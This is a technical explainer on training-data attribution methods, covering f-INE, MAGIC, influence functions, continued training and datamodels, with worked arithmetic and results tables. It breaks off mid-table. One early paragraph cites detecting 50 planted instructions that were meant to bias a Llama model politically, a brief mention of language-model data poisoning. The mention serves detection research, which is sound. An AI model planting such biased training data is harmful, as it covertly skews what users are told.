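Panda and colleagues' algorithm, also called f-INE, estimates μ from the gradients of a single run. After each epoch, it measures how well the test example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of a random batch that includes the training example, and with that of a batch that doesn't. It also trains a second network alongside the first and subtracts that network's alignment scores to remove trends the two share. It treats each set of scores as a sample from one of the two distributions, tries every threshold for distinguishing them, and keeps the largest μ.

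Both collections come from a network that trains on the example throughout, so f-INE never uses a model trained without it. Keeping the largest μ over many thresholds also pushes scores away from zero, so an example with no effect would still get a positive or negative score.

f-INE performs better in practice than these objections might suggest. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model, on data that contained 50 instructions written to bias it against Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less relative to their size. But finding planted data is a different task from predicting the effect of one removal, and nobody has compared f-INE's scores with the results of retraining.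 Greater stability alone does not show that the scores are accurate, since Nguyen and colleagues warned about estimates that are much steadier than the effects they are meant to predict.

### Shifts in mean, variance and Wasserstein distance

Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the whole distribution as the target and let the user choose how to compare P with Q. Besides the difference in means, they consider the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance. For a single numerical output, the Wasserstein distance has a simple recipe. Sort the outputs of the runs with the example and those of the runs without it, match them in order, and take the root of the average squared difference. If both distributions are bell curves,

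W² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

The distance therefore responds to a shift, a change in spread, or both, but it has no sign, so it cannot show whether the example helped or harmed.

For Panda and colleagues' two removals, with the same seed noise as before, the three measures give these results:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Gain of 0.1 in every run | Gain of 1 in a tenth of runs |
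|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | stays at 0.15 | rises from 0.15 to 0.34 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The mean gives a tie, and both of the other measures put the second removal first.

The choice of measure changes which examples rank as most influential in trained networks too. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' small regression example, the point whose removal sharply increases the spread has the largest Wasserstein distance, but the point next to it has the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal would change the variance of an output but barely change its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. For an image generator trained on paintings, the most influential training images also differed between the mean, the Wasserstein distance and a single seed, although that comparison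 used only five networks and no retraining.

They also removed 20 random subsets, each a tenth of the training data, retrained 50 times without each, and ranked the subsets separately by the size of the shift in mean, by Wasserstein distance and by change in variance. They measured how far the rankings differ by displacement, the total number of places the subsets would have to move to turn one ranking into another. The maximum displacement is 200, and the average for two random rankings is 133.

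| Data | Rankings compared | Shared top tenth | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | mean and Wasserstein | 47% | 27.4 |
| Concrete | mean and variance | 8% | 129.7 |
| MNIST | mean and Wasserstein | 54% | 32.2 |
| MNIST | mean and variance | 11% | 106.3 |

The Wasserstein ranking mostly follows the mean ranking, as expected from the formula for bell curves when changes in spread are small, while the variance ranking is almost unrelated to the mean ranking. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue for testing attribution methods on more than the mean, and they recommend the Wasserstein distance as the standard.

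Noise could explain part of the disagreement about variance. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% if the outputs are normally distributed. Unless removing a tenth of the data changes the variance by at least that much, the variance ranking is largely random, and a random ranking would disagree with the ranking by mean just as much as a meaningful one. Correlating the variance rankings from two separate sets of 50 seeds would show whether they are mostly noise. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that unrolled differentiation predicted the variance changes better than the other methods did, which would be hard to explain if the measured changes were only noise.

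This problem is much worse for single removals. Reducing the standard error to the size of a 1% change in variance takes about 40,000 unpaired runs per arm. The Wasserstein distance is also never smaller than the difference between the two sample means, so even when an example has no effect, 200 unpaired runs per arm with σ = 0.1 typically give a distance of at least 0.01, ten times the effect in the earlier calculation. Averaging over repeated experiments does not remove this error, because the distance is never negative and its errors cannot cancel as they do in a difference of means. To use the distance for one example, an experimenter should therefore also compute it between two groups of runs on identical data and count only the excess over that baseline.

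## Fixing the seed and asking about one particular model

An average over seeds cannot explain why one deployed network misclassified a particular image of a cat. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore propose single-model attribution, which holds fixed every random choice made in training that network to study how it would have turned out with different training data.

### The part of the error that comes from the seed

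Give every training example a weight, with 1 meaning that it counts as usual and 0 meaning that training ignores it. Let w be the list of these example weights, f(w) the output after training with them, and p(w) a method's prediction of that output. Averaged over training randomness, the squared error splits in two:

E[(p(w) − f(w))²] = (p(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)].

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term reducible because a better method can make it smaller. The second term is the seed variance, which they call irreducible because it is the same for every method. In the invented example of the misread cat, the loss without the armchair image averaged 2.07 over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A method that predicted 2.07 would have no reducible error but would typically miss a single run's loss by about 0.17, eight times the average effect of the image.

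If every random choice is fixed, f(w) has only one value for each w. The second term is therefore zero, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

Fixing the seed makes its influence part of the attribution target rather than removing it. With seed 1, a perfect single-model method would predict that removing the armchair image raises the loss by 0.39, including whatever part of that increase is accidental.

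### Differentiating backwards through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight, then extrapolates to a weight of zero. For plain gradient descent, each training step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × [sum over the batch of w_i ∇L(z_i, θ(t))],

where η is the learning rate divided by the batch size. Setting w_i to zero drops that example's gradient and leaves the rest of the batch as it was.

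After training, MAGIC works backwards from the last step. Let Δ(t) be the rate at which the final output changes with the network's weights at step t. At the end of training this is the ordinary gradient of the output. At each earlier step, the method first records a contribution for every example in the batch,

−η ∇L(z_i, θ(t))ᵀ Δ(t+1),

and then carries the sensitivity back one step:

Δ(t) = (I − ηH) Δ(t+1).

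An example's score is the sum of its contributions over the training run. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their scores and reversing the sign. Optimizers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, need a longer version of this calculation. MAGIC works backwards from one output to score every example, while unrolled differentiation, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it, works forwards from one example to find its effect on all outputs.

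A network with one weight and two training steps shows the arithmetic. The weight θ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and an example with target y has the loss ½(θ − y)². Example A, with target 2, is the first batch and moves θ to 1. Example B, with target 4, is the second batch and moves θ to 2.5. The output is the final θ.

MAGIC works backwards from the end of training, where Δ is 1, so B's score is −0.5 × (1 − 4) × 1 = 1.5. The curvature of B's loss is 1, so Δ is 0.5 just before B's step, and A's score is −0.5 × (0 − 2) × 0.5 = 0.5. MAGIC therefore predicts that the output will fall to 2 without A and to 1 without B, and retraining gives exactly those values. Without either example, it predicts 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, but the true answer is 0. Adding separate scores cannot account for how the effect of one example depends on whether the other is present.

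The backward pass needs the network's state at every step in reverse order, and storing every state takes too much space. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues solved this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. In total, this takes as much computation as three to five training runs per test output, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom tested.

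For a single puzzling prediction, this takes far less computation than removing training images one at a time, since one backward pass scores all 50,000 images and removing each in turn would take 50,000 runs. The advantage disappears when there are many predictions to explain. Covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, about the same as removing every training image in turn with that seed.

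Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can return a weighted sum of the scores for many test outputs. They measure a limited number of these sums and estimate each output's scores from them, with one extra forward calculation per measurement. They tested two algorithms on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights. One recovered the scores better than other methods with the same budget, and the other was better at predicting the results of retraining.

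### How well the predictions match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of training examples and retraining with the same random choices. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, while the earlier methods TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while the other methods' predictions had to be rescaled to be plotted on the same graph as the true losses.

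The scores fall as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, since a straight-line approximation gets less accurate further from the full dataset, as it did in the two-step run when both examples were missing.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they aim to predict the average over seeds. Vary and colleagues define the standard LDS with that average as the attribution target, and seed noise would lower the score of even a method that predicted the average perfectly if it were tested against a single seed. The score of 0.25 shows that these methods cannot predict what happens to a particular model, but it doesn't measure how well they predict the average.

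Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, independently replicated one of the experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on reduced data, and measured the effects on 50 test texts. MAGIC scored 0.983, the approximate unrolling method of Bae and colleagues scored 0.387, and EK-FAC scored 0.257.

They also tested MAGIC on a language model with seven billion weights, which they had fine-tuned mostly on text related to a biosecurity test. Dropping the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. So the scores can be used to find influential data even when the removal is large, though they didn't compare MAGIC with a rival method here.

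### From 500 images to one

One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and one per cent of the Gemma data is about 2,700 examples, so these experiments do not test the removal of a single example. Whether their accuracy carries over to that case depends on why the scores fall short of 1.

Suppose the correlation of 0.96 falls short of 1 because of jitter, an arbitrary change in the output that has the same size however many images are missing. The jitter would then have about 8.5% of the variance of the group effects. But the effects of random groups of 500 images have about 500 times the variance of single-image effects. For single images, the jitter would therefore have about 43 times the variance of the effects, and the correlation would drop to 0.15.

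If the shortfall comes from curvature, single removals should score better than 0.96, because they are smaller steps away from the full dataset. The score declines at larger removals, which favours this explanation, since jitter would matter less as the groups grew. However, jitter could become the larger source of error at some point below 1%. Ilyas and Engstrom do not report removals of single images, although their classifier trains in three to five minutes, so 100 such removals would take only five to eight hours.

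Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, come closer to such a test. They removed one example from one training step, kept the rest of the run the same, and compared the change in loss with a first-order prediction. Like MAGIC, their method follows the actual run, including the Adam-type optimizer, but they did not test MAGIC itself. The table shows the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model.

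| Model and data | Highest learning rate | Correlation | Lowest learning rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 |

Seed noise cannot explain the low correlations, because the seed was fixed, and Deng and colleagues found that hardware rounding contributed little. They attribute the low correlations to the linear approximation, whose errors grow with the learning rate and accumulate over the remaining steps. When only a few steps remained, the predictions ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate. Some of the error may also come from the efficient method they built on, which approximates the curvature. The good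 scores for the MNIST networks come from training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is very low for these networks, whereas 10⁻³ is ordinary.

### When a straight line is a good guide

MAGIC requires training to be smooth in the example weights, meaning that a small change in those weights changes the output's gradient only slightly. If lowering an image's weight by 0.01 raises a loss by some amount, lowering it by 0.02 should raise the loss by about twice as much. If training isn't smooth, the loss can jump up and down as the weight changes, and the slope at the starting point is no use for predicting the effect of removing the image.

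Standard training often fails this requirement. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, many of the derivatives came out infinite. This is probably because small perturbations grow, since the matrix I − ηH that makes nearby runs diverge also propagates Δ backwards.

They measure smoothness with three training runs that share all their random choices. The first uses the original setup, the second changes it by a small amount in a random direction, and the third changes it by twice that amount. For each weight j of the final network, one compares the direction of the first move, from θ₀ to θ₁, with that of the second, from θ₁ to θ₂:

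smoothness = [sum over j of d_j × sign(θ₁ − θ₀)_j × sign(θ₂ − θ₁)_j] / [sum over j of d_j],

where d_j is the distance between θ₀ and θ₂ for that weight. A score of 1 means that every weight kept moving in the same direction. If the three runs ended in unrelated networks, the score would be about 0.

The measure ignores how far a weight moves, so a weight that moves by 1 unit and then by 10 counts as perfectly smooth. Engstrom and colleagues also measured smoothness by changing the pixels of 1,000 training images. MAGIC requires smoothness in the example weights, which is a related but different property.

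In the ResNet-9 experiments, training became smoother with a wider network, normalisation layers placed before the activation functions, and a scaled-down final output. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones. MAGIC's CIFAR-10 result comes from a network of this kind, with 2.5 times the usual width and its final layer scaled by 0.04.

A developer who plans ahead can train smoothly, record the order of the data and use deterministic arithmetic, then later apply MAGIC to the resulting model. But if a model already in use was trained the standard way, retraining it smoothly produces a different model, which may not even make the mistake that prompted the question.

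### Starting the clock after a few hundred steps

Ilyas and Engstrom offer a simpler workaround: train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting weights as the starting point. They report that this is enough to make training smooth, which is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training.

The drawback is that the scores don't cover anything learned in those first steps. If training passes over the data many times, an image still gets a score for its later appearances, but the comparison is with a model whose starting weights the image already helped to shape, not one trained without it. If training passes over the data only once, the examples used in the first steps get no score. The same limit applies to the Gemma and GPT-2 experiments, which started from already trained models and scored only the fine-tuning data.

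A few hundred steps are not always enough. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then scored 512-token blocks with MAGIC. For a model with 86 million weights, they tried to differentiate through all 30,518 steps. The sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. At 0.5% per step, a number grows by a factor of 10³⁸, roughly the limit of a 32-bit floating-point format, in about 17,500 steps.

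Capping the sensitivity at each step kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. With only 12 removals per seed, the correlation between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a modest real correlation is possible, but one near 0.9 is very unlikely.

Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues restarted a model with 152 million weights from four saved points, trained it for another 100 steps on new data, and scored only those steps. The median LDS for removing 1% of the blocks was 0.99 at three of the points and 0.86 at the other, where the model was just beginning to solve the test problems.

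The reliable stretch was short, though. For the smaller model, starting at step 2,755, the score was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. This was long after the first few hundred steps, and the number of steps doesn't fully explain the drop either, since the 600-step ResNet-9 run scored 0.96. Smaller batches also lowered the scores in Lee and colleagues' tests, and their models were learning a new skill during the scored stretches.

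Their measurements also show how small the effect of one block can be with the seed fixed. At the last of the four points, the changes in loss from removing 1% of the data, or 256 blocks, had a standard deviation of 6 × 10⁻⁶. If the effects of separate blocks add up, a single block's effect would be about a sixteenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss calculation is accurate only to about 10⁻⁶, so rounding would hide the effect even without seed noise.

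### Whether a fixed seed keeps two runs together

Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that two runs with the same seed may not stay close, in which case a small adjustment to the original network does little to predict the retrained one. They add that deleting an example shifts the later ones into different batches.

MAGIC keeps the batches the same because an example with a weight of zero keeps its place. This is only one meaning of "without the example". A developer who deleted the file and reran the same program would usually get a new shuffle. If training is sensitive to that change, the two procedures give different results, and it is hard to say which one shows the model that would have existed without the example.

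Same-seed runs diverge in much of standard training, including Jordan's long runs, but smooth training keeps them together, at least for changes the size of removing 500 images. MAGIC's linear predictions reached 0.96 for a ResNet-9, which was, like Jordan's, a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They could not have done so if removing 500 images had produced an unrelated network each time.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues support their view with an experiment on pruning, the removal of training data to improve a model. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 10 seeds and used influence functions to find images whose removal should lower the validation loss. In one version, each seed got its own list of 5,000 images to remove, based on that seed's network. In the other, all 10 seeds shared one list based on the average prediction. They then retrained with the same seeds. Both versions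 improved accuracy over training on all the data, but the shared list improved it more on average.

The paper argues that if the influence functions predicted each model perfectly, the individual lists should have done at least as well as the shared one. The shared list's better performance is good evidence that these influence functions predict single models poorly, but much weaker evidence against asking about single models. The scores came from EK-FAC, which uses only the final network. Averaging 10 sets of scores also reduces the error in each score, so a shared list could win even if every seed had its own best list. And removing a tenth of the data is a large change for any linear method to predict. Repeating the experiment using MAGIC and smooth training, and giving examples zero weight instead of deleting them, would be a fairer test.

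### One model's scores and another's

An accurate answer about one model may be almost no help in predicting the answer for another. Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC's rankings of training blocks between models with different seeds and found correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. Among stretches of training that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or a small numerical constant, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The rankings predicted the results of retraining well for most of the models they came from, so inaccurate scores are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

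Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over many seeds would also give the expected effect, while a method that predicts only the average cannot recover the effect for one model. The low correlations suggest that this averaging would take many seeds. At the bottom of the range, scores from different seeds would have no shared part to estimate. At 0.08, the top of the range, the seed-specific part of a score has about 11.5 times the variance of the shared part, so averaging 12 models would make the two about equal. This would take as much compute as 36 to 60 training runs per test output, far less than thousands of real removals, but training would have to be smooth for every seed.

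The kind of data that mattered was much more consistent than the effect of any one block. Across seeds and training settings, worked arithmetic solutions and isolated arithmetic facts were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. But whether a particular worked solution helped or harmed depended on the run.

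## Continuing training from the finished model with and without an example

MAGIC tends to work better when the scored stretch of training starts late. The latest possible starting point is the finished model, which can be trained further with and without an example to compare the results. Both runs start from the same final weights, so they skip the chaotic early phase, and a small change this late usually leaves a network in the same low-loss region. The comparison needs only the weights and the training data, so it also works for someone who has downloaded a model without a record of how its developer trained it.

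Koh and Liang used an early version of this test on a convolutional network. They took the 100 training images with the most influence on a misclassified digit, removed them one at a time, and each time trained for another 30,000 steps from the final weights. They called this leave-one-out retraining. The starting point makes no difference in a convex model such as logistic regression, but in a deep network, continuing from the final weights can give a different result from training again from scratch.

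### Five gaps between influence functions and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared full retraining without an example to the influence-function estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time. They measured each step as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data.

| Step | What changes | Two-hidden-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Small transformer, Penn Treebank |
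|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | training continues from the final weights instead of starting again | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | a penalty (the damping term) keeps the weights near their final values | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | the network's current predictions replace the training labels as the thing to fit | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | a straight-line approximation replaces actual training | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
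| Solver error | a fast approximate method solves the resulting equations | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

In logistic regression, all five terms were 0.000. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up nearly all of the total, although the proximity gap was tiny in some of the smaller networks.

Most of the warm-start gap probably arises because training amplifies small differences. The run restarted from scratch had the same initial weights as the original run and the same batch order for the length of the original run. If training had not amplified the effect of removing the example, the restarted run would have come close to the original's final weights, and the gap would have been small.

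The small linearisation errors are weaker evidence for the approximation than they seem. When a penalty keeps the network close to the original, removing one example barely changes it. The true and approximate results are therefore both close to the original network, and so to each other, even if the approximation gets the direction of the change wrong. Correlations are better evidence because they ignore the overall size of the effects.

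### The proximal response

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give an accurate answer to a different question. They call the quantity that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) × [D₁(θ) + … + D_N(θ)] − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_f‖²,

where θ_f stands for the final weights and λ is the damping strength. D_i is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the network's output on example i has moved from its output at θ_f. For a loss of half the squared error, it is half the squared change in the prediction. The −L(z, θ)/N term raises the loss on the removed example z, and the λ term keeps the weights close to where they were.

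Without the −L(z, θ)/N term, the minimum is at θ_f, even if training stopped early. Any movement away from θ_f therefore comes from removing z. The resulting network does worse on z, but its predictions on the training data otherwise change as little as possible.

Over 20 removals for a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST, the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions had a correlation of 0.81 with the proximal response, 0.02 with continued training and 0.09 with retraining from scratch. The first correlation is high partly by construction, because the influence function is a linear approximation to the proximal response. It shows that the approximation works, but not that users want to know the proximal response.

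Researchers have still adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to interpret influence functions for networks that have not converged. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) concludes more generally that researchers must specify what an estimate is meant to estimate before asking whether it is accurate.

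### Separating the removal from the extra training

If the original model had not converged, the change that Koh and Liang's version of the test measures may come from the additional training steps and have little to do with the missing example. Bae and colleagues describe this flaw in an appendix to their 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation.

Suppose a model predicts the same number for every input, and its four training targets are 1, 2, 3 and 6. With squared error, the best prediction is their mean, 3, but training stopped early, at 2. If we continue training on all four targets until convergence, the prediction rises to 3. If we delete the 1 first, it rises to 3.67, so the deletion accounts for only 0.67 of the 1.67 increase. If we delete the 6 instead, the prediction stays at 2, but the effect of the deletion is −1 because further training on all four targets would have raised the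 prediction to 3.

The remedy is to continue a second run for just as long on the full data. Bae and colleagues had already tried this in a 2022 paper. They added the difference between the two runs' final weights to the original weights and measured the test loss at the result. The table gives the correlation between influence-function predictions and each possible target, for networks with two hidden layers.

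| Data | Retraining from scratch | Continuing without the example | Continuing, corrected by a second run | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | −0.16 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.19 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

With only 20 removals, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the values in the retraining column are indistinguishable from zero. The corrected figures are well above what chance would produce, and they come from an ordinary training objective.

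For a convex model like the one with four targets, the corrected effect equals the leave-one-out effect, so the objection no longer applies. For a deep network, the correction removes any change that the extra steps make equally to both runs, but not arbitrary differences that develop between the runs, which still have to be averaged away. Another limitation is that the result describes a model that has trained for longer than the one in use.

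### Further training as a target in its own right

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, combine the correction with averaging. They argue that someone who has only a finished model cannot go back and find out what an example contributed to it, but can measure how sensitive the model is to that example now. Their target is

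E[f(θ_f + Δ(D∖z, s)) − f(θ_f + Δ(D, s))],

where Δ(D, s) is the change in the weights after further training on dataset D, and s is now the seed that sets the order of the data in that further training. They prefer this to the proximal response because it uses a standard training objective, while the proximal one is tailored to influence functions.

This target is a compromise between single-model attribution and the expected leave-one-out effect, because it starts from one particular network but averages over many ways training might continue. Wei and colleagues used 100 data orders for each example they left out.

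As in an earlier experiment, they also left an example out by subtracting 1/N of its loss from every batch instead of deleting it from its own batch. Over an epoch, this roughly cancels the example's weight and spreads the removal evenly over the steps, so the result depends less on where the example falls in the shuffle.

The experiments covered four tabular datasets (concrete strength, energy efficiency, credit and census income), CIFAR-10 images, and SST-2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment. Wei and colleagues left out 100 training examples from each table, and 50 each from CIFAR-10 and SST-2. They used small networks for the tables, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a fine-tuned BERT for SST-2. Further training used a tenth of the original learning rate and lasted from one epoch for BERT to 500 for the smallest tables. Each BERT run took about 12 minutes, and all the runs for each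 example left out took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

The correction worked less well on the census and sentiment data, where subtracting the full-data run left a shift that was common to all the examples and varied during training. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples. This removes the shift, but a score of zero then means that an example has an average effect for the group, rather than no effect.

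Both corrections subtract the same number from every example's score for a given test output, so they can change the size and sign of a measured effect but not how the examples rank. If the extra training has scrambled the ranking, only averaging over more runs can help.

### How well gradient methods predict it

Wei and colleagues measured how closely eight attribution methods matched this target, using cosine similarity, which resembles a correlation but also penalises a constant shift. The simplest method, Grad-Dot, takes the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients and ignores curvature. It was among the most accurate after a little further training, then got worse as training continued. On the tabular data, influence functions computed with the more careful solvers held steady or improved, but never matched Grad-Dot's best scores.

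Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. In SST-2, the same two training texts had the most influence on almost every test text, and nearly all other effects were close to zero. One was "a fresh infusion", labelled positive. A method's score on SST-2 therefore depends largely on how it treats those two texts.

Averaging over more data orders raised the agreement in every case, with most of the improvement coming from the first 10 to 20 orders. Starting from the final weights therefore reduces the noise but does not remove it.

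On the concrete and energy data, the methods' scores barely correlated with the results of retraining from scratch. This could be because the two targets really differ, or because noise hides whatever they share. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw agreement on the concrete data only after averaging over hundreds of seeds.

### Why agreement fades

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence-type methods, including convexity and an invertible Hessian. They found ways around four of them. The remaining one is that the final weights move in proportion to a small change in an example's weight. They proved that if the example's weight changes by ε, the distance between the two runs is at most

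C ε S (1 + e^(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the weights move.

For a fixed amount of training, the bound is proportional to ε, so a straight-line prediction is reasonable if ε is small enough. But the bound grows exponentially with S, so after enough steps, removing a whole example may be too large a change for a straight-line prediction.

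Schioppa and colleagues measured how fast runs actually separate, since an upper bound only limits how fast they can. They continued training BERT on SST-2 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the batch order and other random choices fixed. The distance between the runs grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted exponents were between 30 and 130. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which is common for fine-tuning BERT, the distance would then grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 770 to 3,300 steps.

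A second experiment slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in loss on 16 test examples with the predicted changes. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined further. Each reduction applied at every step, so its effects could keep accumulating, unlike those of a single late perturbation.

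Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited stretch of fine-tuning. This conclusion may be too strong for small networks, since some influence-function methods kept their accuracy on Wei and colleagues' tabular data. Schioppa and colleagues also used a single batch order per comparison, so noise specific to that order could have lowered their correlations. For larger networks, though, crude approximations do not seem to be the only cause of the lost accuracy, because even MAGIC, which follows every step, became inaccurate within a few hundred steps in Lee and colleagues' language models.

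The test therefore has no obvious length. After too few training steps, the effect may be too small to measure, and after too many, it no longer describes the model being explained. Wei and colleagues leave the choice open.

### What a finished model can still reveal

Further training cannot show how an example affected the network early in training. By the end of training, the network may fit a memorised image so well that the image's gradient is close to zero. Leaving the image out of a few more epochs may then change very little, even if the network would never have learned the image's label without it. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of retraining only the last layer failed for a similar reason.

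The problem is worse when training has several stages. Suppose a developer trains a model on web text and then fine-tunes it on instructions. Further training on the instructions never uses the web text, so it cannot measure the effect of a web page. Further training on both would measure the page's effect in a stage of training that never took place. Bae and colleagues make a related point about influence functions, which cannot separate the stages and rely on the assumption that the final weights are optimal for all the data.

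In reinforcement learning, even "continue without the example" is ambiguous, because the model's behaviour affects which data it collects next. An experimenter can replay the data the original model collected or let the altered model collect its own. Rege shows that these two methods can give effects with opposite signs.

So further training is a good way to find out how including an example would change a planned fine-tuning run, but not to decide what to drop before training a new model from scratch or whether a copyrighted text helped create an existing one.

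It can also help correct wrong predictions and find labelling errors. Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions by finding the 50 training examples that most supported each one, relabelling them with the right answer for the test example, and fine-tuning for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far better than relabelling random examples, but for the ResNet it worked only slightly better, with the success rate rising by about 2%. Bae and colleagues tested the search for labelling errors by giving random labels to a tenth of an MNIST subset and ranking the images by their proximal response. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the errors. Neither task requires knowing what retraining from scratch would have done.

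For the cat that the classifier labels as a dog, an engineer could continue training with and without the armchair image, using 10 or 20 data orders. If the classifier labels the cat correctly only in the runs without the image, removing the image and fine-tuning is a workable fix. If the label stays wrong in both sets of runs, the image may still have caused the original mistake.

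## Removing many examples at once to get a measurable effect

Continuing from the final weights reduces noise by keeping two runs close together. An experimenter can instead make the effect larger by removing thousands of training examples at once, which may change the output enough to stand out from the seed noise. The experimenter can then test an attribution method by checking whether its individual scores for the removed examples add up to the observed change.

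The effect of removing a group of examples usually grows more slowly than the size of the group, because helpful and harmful examples partly cancel. If single effects add up and have mixed signs, the typical effect of removing k random examples from a large dataset grows as √k. Removing 100 examples therefore has about ten times the effect of removing one, while seed noise stays roughly the same.

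### From datamodels to a test of other methods

In 2022, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used random subsets to build datamodels, which predict a network's output from the list of examples it trained on. As Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *TRAK*, the experimenter draws m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data, trains a network on each, and records its output f on one test example. A regression then finds the score β_i for each training example i that minimises

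(1/m) × sum over j of [(sum of β_i for i in S_j) − f(S_j)]² + κ × sum over i of |β_i|.

The first part favors scores whose sums match the outputs. The second, whose strength is κ, pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. Every run provides information about every example, since each example is either in the subset or missing from it. Even so, accurate scores can require tens or hundreds of thousands of runs.

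Park and colleagues turned the same idea into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test for methods that need less compute. They considered using leave-one-out effects as the ground truth but judged that measuring them for large models would take too much compute. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye would be subjective, and success at a task such as finding wrong labels might not carry over to other uses.

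To compute the linear datamodeling score of a data attribution method, the experimenter draws random subsets, each containing a fixed share α of the training data, and trains several networks on each subset with different seeds. For each test example, the measured result for a subset is the average output of its networks, and the predicted result is the sum of the method's scores for the training examples in the subset. The experimenter calculates the rank correlation between measured and predicted results across subsets, then averages it over many test examples.

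Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores A = 3, B = 1, C = −2 and D = 0.5, and the experimenter trains on four subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Predicted | Measured | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
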